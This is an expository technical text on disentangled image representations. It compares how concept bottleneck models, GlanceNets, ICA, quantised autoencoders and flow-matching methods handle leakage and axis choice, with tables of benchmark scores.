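Pairs of images are another source of information. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, mention methods that use pairs in which only one or a few factors differ, a form of supervision that Shu and colleagues analysed in 2020. Suppose two images show shapes of the same size in different positions, and their codes are (1.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4). A 45° rotation changes the codes to (1.13, −0.57) and (0.42, 0.14). Both variables now differ, so a method that requires one of them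 to stay the same within each pair can reject the rotation.

Pairs of shapes that share a size cannot rule out every code that mixes position with size. A network could use the second variable for size and have the first increase from left to right for small shapes but from right to left for large ones. If position is independent of size and spread evenly about the centre, this code has the same distribution as the natural one, and it passes every comparison between shapes of equal size. Pairs with the same position and different sizes would reveal the problem.

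Neither labels nor pairs remove the encoder noise. A GlanceNet still assigns a distribution to each image, although in practice it classifies the image from the mean code.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", from an image and then uses those predictions to choose a final label, such as the species of a bird. A variable can predict its concept perfectly and still contain other information, a problem known as leakage. The code of one image can therefore be harder to read than it seems, even though every variable has a name and ordinary versions of the model involve no random draw.

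Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a simple task in which the final label is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. A network might learn the following values for the variable named after concept 1:

| Concepts present | Value of the variable | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | No |
| Only concept 2 | 0.4 | Yes |
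| Concept 1, with or without concept 2 | 0.9 | Yes |

Someone who reads any value above 0.5 as "present" will always be right about concept 1. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 reveals the final label, which concept 1 alone does not determine.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by taking the information that the learned variable provides about the final label, subtracting the information that the true concept provides, and dividing by the entropy of the label. If all four combinations of concepts are equally common, the true concept provides 38% of the information needed to determine the label and the variable in the table provides all of it, so the leakage score is 0.62.

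They also compared two models trained on 3DShapes, both with perfect concept accuracy. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model predicted the final label as well as a classifier trained on true concepts. The second model, trained with a tenth of the weight on concept labels, fell 67 percentage points short of that classifier. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also warns that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly hurt a model's performance.

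In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, giving concept labels more weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. A stricter solution is to train the two stages separately and round every concept to "present" or "absent" before predicting the final label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an ad hoc limit on information. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 in the example, but it would also remove the difference between an uncertain 0.55 and a near-certain 0.95.

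### What GlanceNets do about leakage

Marconato and colleagues tested GlanceNets on images unlike those used in training. In the first test, each network learned one variable for the digit 4 and another for the digit 5, using only images of those digits. A linear classifier then used the two variables to sort the other eight digits into odd and even. Its accuracy would be 50% if the variables contained nothing relevant. The leakage score is twice the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, so an accuracy of 64% gives a score of 28%.

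In the second test, the networks learned variables for shape, size and rotation from dSprites images with almost no variation in position. The classifier then had to predict a label that depended only on position.

| Network | Leakage, digits | Leakage, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | close to 0 |

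The last two rows differ only in whether the model rejects unfamiliar images. A GlanceNet rejects an image if its code is far from the centre of every class in the training data, or if the reconstruction is poor. It rejected about 85% of the digits in the first test, and Marconato and colleagues assigned those images random labels. So the leakage score could not have exceeded about 15%, even if the classifier had sorted every remaining image correctly.

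The low scores therefore come from rejecting most of the codes, not from cleaner codes. Without rejection, a VAE trained with full labels leaked more than the ordinary bottleneck. Rejection is still useful to someone reading a single code, because it indicates that the variables' names may not apply to that image, which σ often does not indicate. However, the thresholds also reject about 5% of the training images.

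Later work has made leakage easier to measure. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating bottleneck models, uses Parisini and colleagues' score. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a different test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The retrained model can predict the final label well only if its concept variables pass on other information. The paper's new model, which represents dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage, while a model with continuous concept values leaked strongly.

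Representing concepts as probability distributions does not prevent leakage either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.108 for a probabilistic bottleneck model, about twice the 0.052 for an ordinary one. Each score comes from a single seed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For example, a model without a concept for scales may be unable to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way.

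The supporting experiment used photographs of birds and only 22 concepts. A bottleneck model with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled variables identified 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about equally well. It also improved when a person corrected its concepts, because its training penalized wrong answers when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones.

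Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five variables with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of them were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models trained with different seeds. Without the penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0.

This is good evidence that a leaking model can use named concepts sensibly. But the 22 named variables can predict the concepts well and still contain hidden information, as in the example with 0.1 and 0.4. A person who reads only those variables also misses whatever raised the accuracy by 26 percentage points.

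Parisini and colleagues give an example of why it matters where a model stores extra information. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model stores information about spread in the variable for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that information. Storing it in separate, unlabelled variables would avoid this problem, although the doctor still could not read them.

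### Finding better axes after training

Nelson and colleagues tested a remedy that computes the code without labels. They trained an ordinary autoencoder, which has no encoder noise, and then used ICA to choose new axes for its codes.

They scored the result by its modularity, a measure that Hsu and colleagues introduced. For each latent variable, the calculation divides the variable's information about its best-matched factor by the sum of its information about each factor. It then rescales the result so that 0 means equal information about every factor and 1 means information about only one. With six factors, a variable scores 0.4 if half of that sum comes from one factor.

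| Data set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Encoder noise is therefore not necessary for separating factors. But most of the lead that the autoencoder with ICA has over the β-VAE comes from 3DShapes, the simplest of the four data sets. ICA hardly changed the autoencoder's score on the photographs of the robot arm, and the lead on Isaac3D is small compared with the standard error of 0.17 for the autoencoder with ICA.

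All these scores are for the best case, because Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose when to stop training and how much weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) to apply. The comparison with β-VAE is still reasonably fair, because those results, which they took from Hsu and colleagues, had the same kind of advantage. Someone with unlabelled photographs could still run ICA but could not choose the model this way. The tests also left out the theorem's rescaling step, because it would have amplified noise in inactive dimensions.

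ICA can also make separately trained networks agree more closely. Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. They measured how much better the codes agreed after the best possible rotation than after matching only the order and signs of the dimensions. ICA achieved 59% of that improvement for one pair and 38% for another, without using one network's codes to align the other's. For a pair of small language models, it achieved 25%.

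The test on cell microscopy is closer to practical use. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on codes from a large masked autoencoder, itself trained on images of cells, to detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene. They tested the classifiers on plates of cells not used to train them. Plates differ for technical reasons, and a classifier that relies on those differences will do badly on new ones.

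The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. All the processed codes were first rescaled so that their dimensions were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

| Gene | Original code | Rescaled | Rescaled, then ICA | Rescaled, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
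| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The last three columns contain the same information with different axes. The classifiers used decision trees, which split on one variable at a time, so they work better when a few variables contain most of the relevant information. ICA gave the best result for all six genes, though it improved on rescaling alone by at most 0.025.

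Its axes therefore separate the effect of altering a gene from other variation somewhat better than random axes do. The test measured only predictions, so it does not show whether a biologist could name the axes.

### Codes without noise

An autoencoder with no noise gives an image the same code every time, but it can also arrange images arbitrarily, like a lookup table. Regularised deterministic autoencoders, which Ghosh and colleagues proposed in 2020, replace the noise with two penalties. One keeps the codes close to the origin, and the other discourages abrupt changes in the decoded image as the code changes, for example by penalising large decoder weights or steep gradients. To generate new images, the user fits a probability distribution to the codes after training, draws new codes from it and decodes them.

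Penalising a code's distance from the origin or the sum of the squared weights in the decoder's first layer does not determine the axes, because a rotation leaves both unchanged. Penalising steep changes in the decoder's output does not help either. That penalty depends on the sum of the squared column lengths of the decoder's Jacobian, which also stays the same under rotation. But a rotation can change the product of those lengths, which a VAE's objective favours keeping small.

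The ordinary autoencoder's modularity of 0.39 fits this analysis. It had weight decay and no encoder noise, and its axes became much more useful only after ICA.

A deterministic encoder also gives no σ. If an image has the code (1.2, 0.03), a reader could not tell from the code alone whether 0.03 is informative or the decoder ignores that dimension. The reader could find out by changing that value slightly and checking whether the decoded image changes. Confidence is harder to recover, because the encoder gives a single code even if the image is so blurred that several would fit. But an ordinary VAE's σ often doesn't rise for blurred images, so the loss is smaller than it seems.

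### Discrete codes

A vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) removes the random draw by rounding. The encoder outputs several vectors, and the network replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. Hsu and colleagues used a codebook of 512 entries with 64 numbers each.

A reader can record each vector by its entry number, such as 317. The numbering is arbitrary, so 318 is no closer in meaning to 317 than 12 is. Without looking at decoded images, nobody could tell from these numbers which of two shapes was larger.

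Hsu and colleagues designed an alternative, the quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE), in which each dimension takes its value from its own list of ten numbers. This favours some axes over others. For example, if horizontal and vertical position each take ten values, two dimensions can represent them exactly. Two dimensions could not represent the sum and difference of the positions exactly, because each of those takes 19 values.

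But rounding does not eliminate every unwanted code. In Dai and Wipf's example, each of the two codes for age and gender has two variables with two values each, so both codes fit the same codebooks. To choose between such codes, Hsu and colleagues use unusually strong weight decay, conjecturing that the simplest decoder will be close to the true one.

QLAE had an average modularity of 0.76 on the four data sets in the ICA comparison, against 0.58 for the VQ-VAE and 0.59 for the β-VAE. Its score fell to 0.63 without the strong weight decay, and to 0.68 when all dimensions shared one list. Discrete codes can therefore favour useful axes, but the result depends on how the network rounds and on what else training penalises.

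Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand why the method works so well. They also worry that it may suit these benchmarks in particular, because their factors are discrete too. As with ICA, they tuned the settings using the true factors.

Rounding can also hide uncertainty. If the permitted values are 0 and 1, an encoder output of 0.49 becomes 0, while 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. A tiny change to an image can therefore move its code by a whole step, and the rounded code does not show how close the output was to the boundary. Keeping the unrounded output would help, though its distance from the boundary is not a probability.

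### Alignment with pretrained vision features

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a VAE to compress images, and a second network learns to generate the compressed codes. In *Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Semantic-Disentangled VAE*, Page, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to make these codes more useful by drawing on DINOv2, a vision model that had learned general features of images.

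The method starts with a trained VAE and adds random noise to its code. A small additional network then predicts DINOv2's features for each part of the image, and training adjusts both the VAE and this network to improve the predictions. The usual VAE losses stay in place, so the encoder still produces a distribution for each image.

The main aim is image quality. The resulting generator reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.21 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

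Page and colleagues say that their VAE has "semantic disentanglement", but they measure this by how well a linear classifier predicts attributes of clothing from the code. Across six VAEs, including two versions of their own, better predictions correlated with better generated images. Like R², this measure cannot distinguish separate variables from rotated ones. The additional network can also blend the variables before comparing them with DINOv2's features. The results therefore do not show that any individual latent variable has a meaning, and the method leaves the code of a single image as hard to read as before.

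### Disentanglement by flow matching

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, aim for both separate factors and good images. Their method compresses an image with a pretrained network. A trainable encoder also turns the image into 20 tokens, each a vector meant to represent one factor.

A third network learns to turn random noise into the compressed image, guided by the tokens. During training, it receives a point on the straight line from a noise sample z₀ to the compressed image z₁ and predicts the line's direction, z₁ − z₀. To generate an image, the method starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions.

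To separate the factors, Chi and colleagues divide the predicted movement at each location among the tokens, in shares that add up to 1, and penalise overlap between the tokens' contributions. With two tokens, the penalty is at its maximum if each is assigned half of the movement at every location, because their contributions are then identical. It is zero if each is assigned all the movement in a different half of the image.

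The table compares the disentanglement part of DCI with the scores of two VAE methods.

| Data set | FactorVAE | Model of Chen and colleagues (2018) | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.487 |
| 3DShapes | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.977 |
| MPI3D (rendered version) | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.710 |

The gains are large, but the overlap penalty accounts for only part of them. Without it, the method still scored 0.637 on the rendered robot arm. Replacing the mechanism that lets each part of the image draw on individual tokens lowered the score more, to 0.440. The method also differs from the VAEs in using another kind of generator and a pretrained compression network, so comparisons with them cannot isolate the effect of flow matching.

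The penalty favours tokens that control different parts of the image, so it discourages separate tokens for overlapping concepts such as a smile and an open mouth. But the high score on 3DShapes, where an object's shape and colour occupy the same area, suggests that overlapping factors can still separate.

Chi and colleagues also replaced individual tokens with those from another image. In their examples, this transferred one property, such as the colour of a wall, and left the others largely unchanged. This evidence is more useful to a reader than image quality because it connects a token to a visible change. On celebrity photographs, the method had an FID of 7.8, compared with 96.3 for FactorVAE. It also scored higher than FactorVAE on matching individual parts of the code to labelled attributes.

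Each token in an image's code is still a vector rather than a single named number, and Chi and colleagues reduced large codes with principal component analysis before calculating the disentanglement scores. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 30 raised the DCI score on the rendered robot arm from 0.649 to 0.757, but also spread the information about each factor over more of the code. The tokens are computed without a random draw, but generation starts from random noise, so the same tokens can produce different images.
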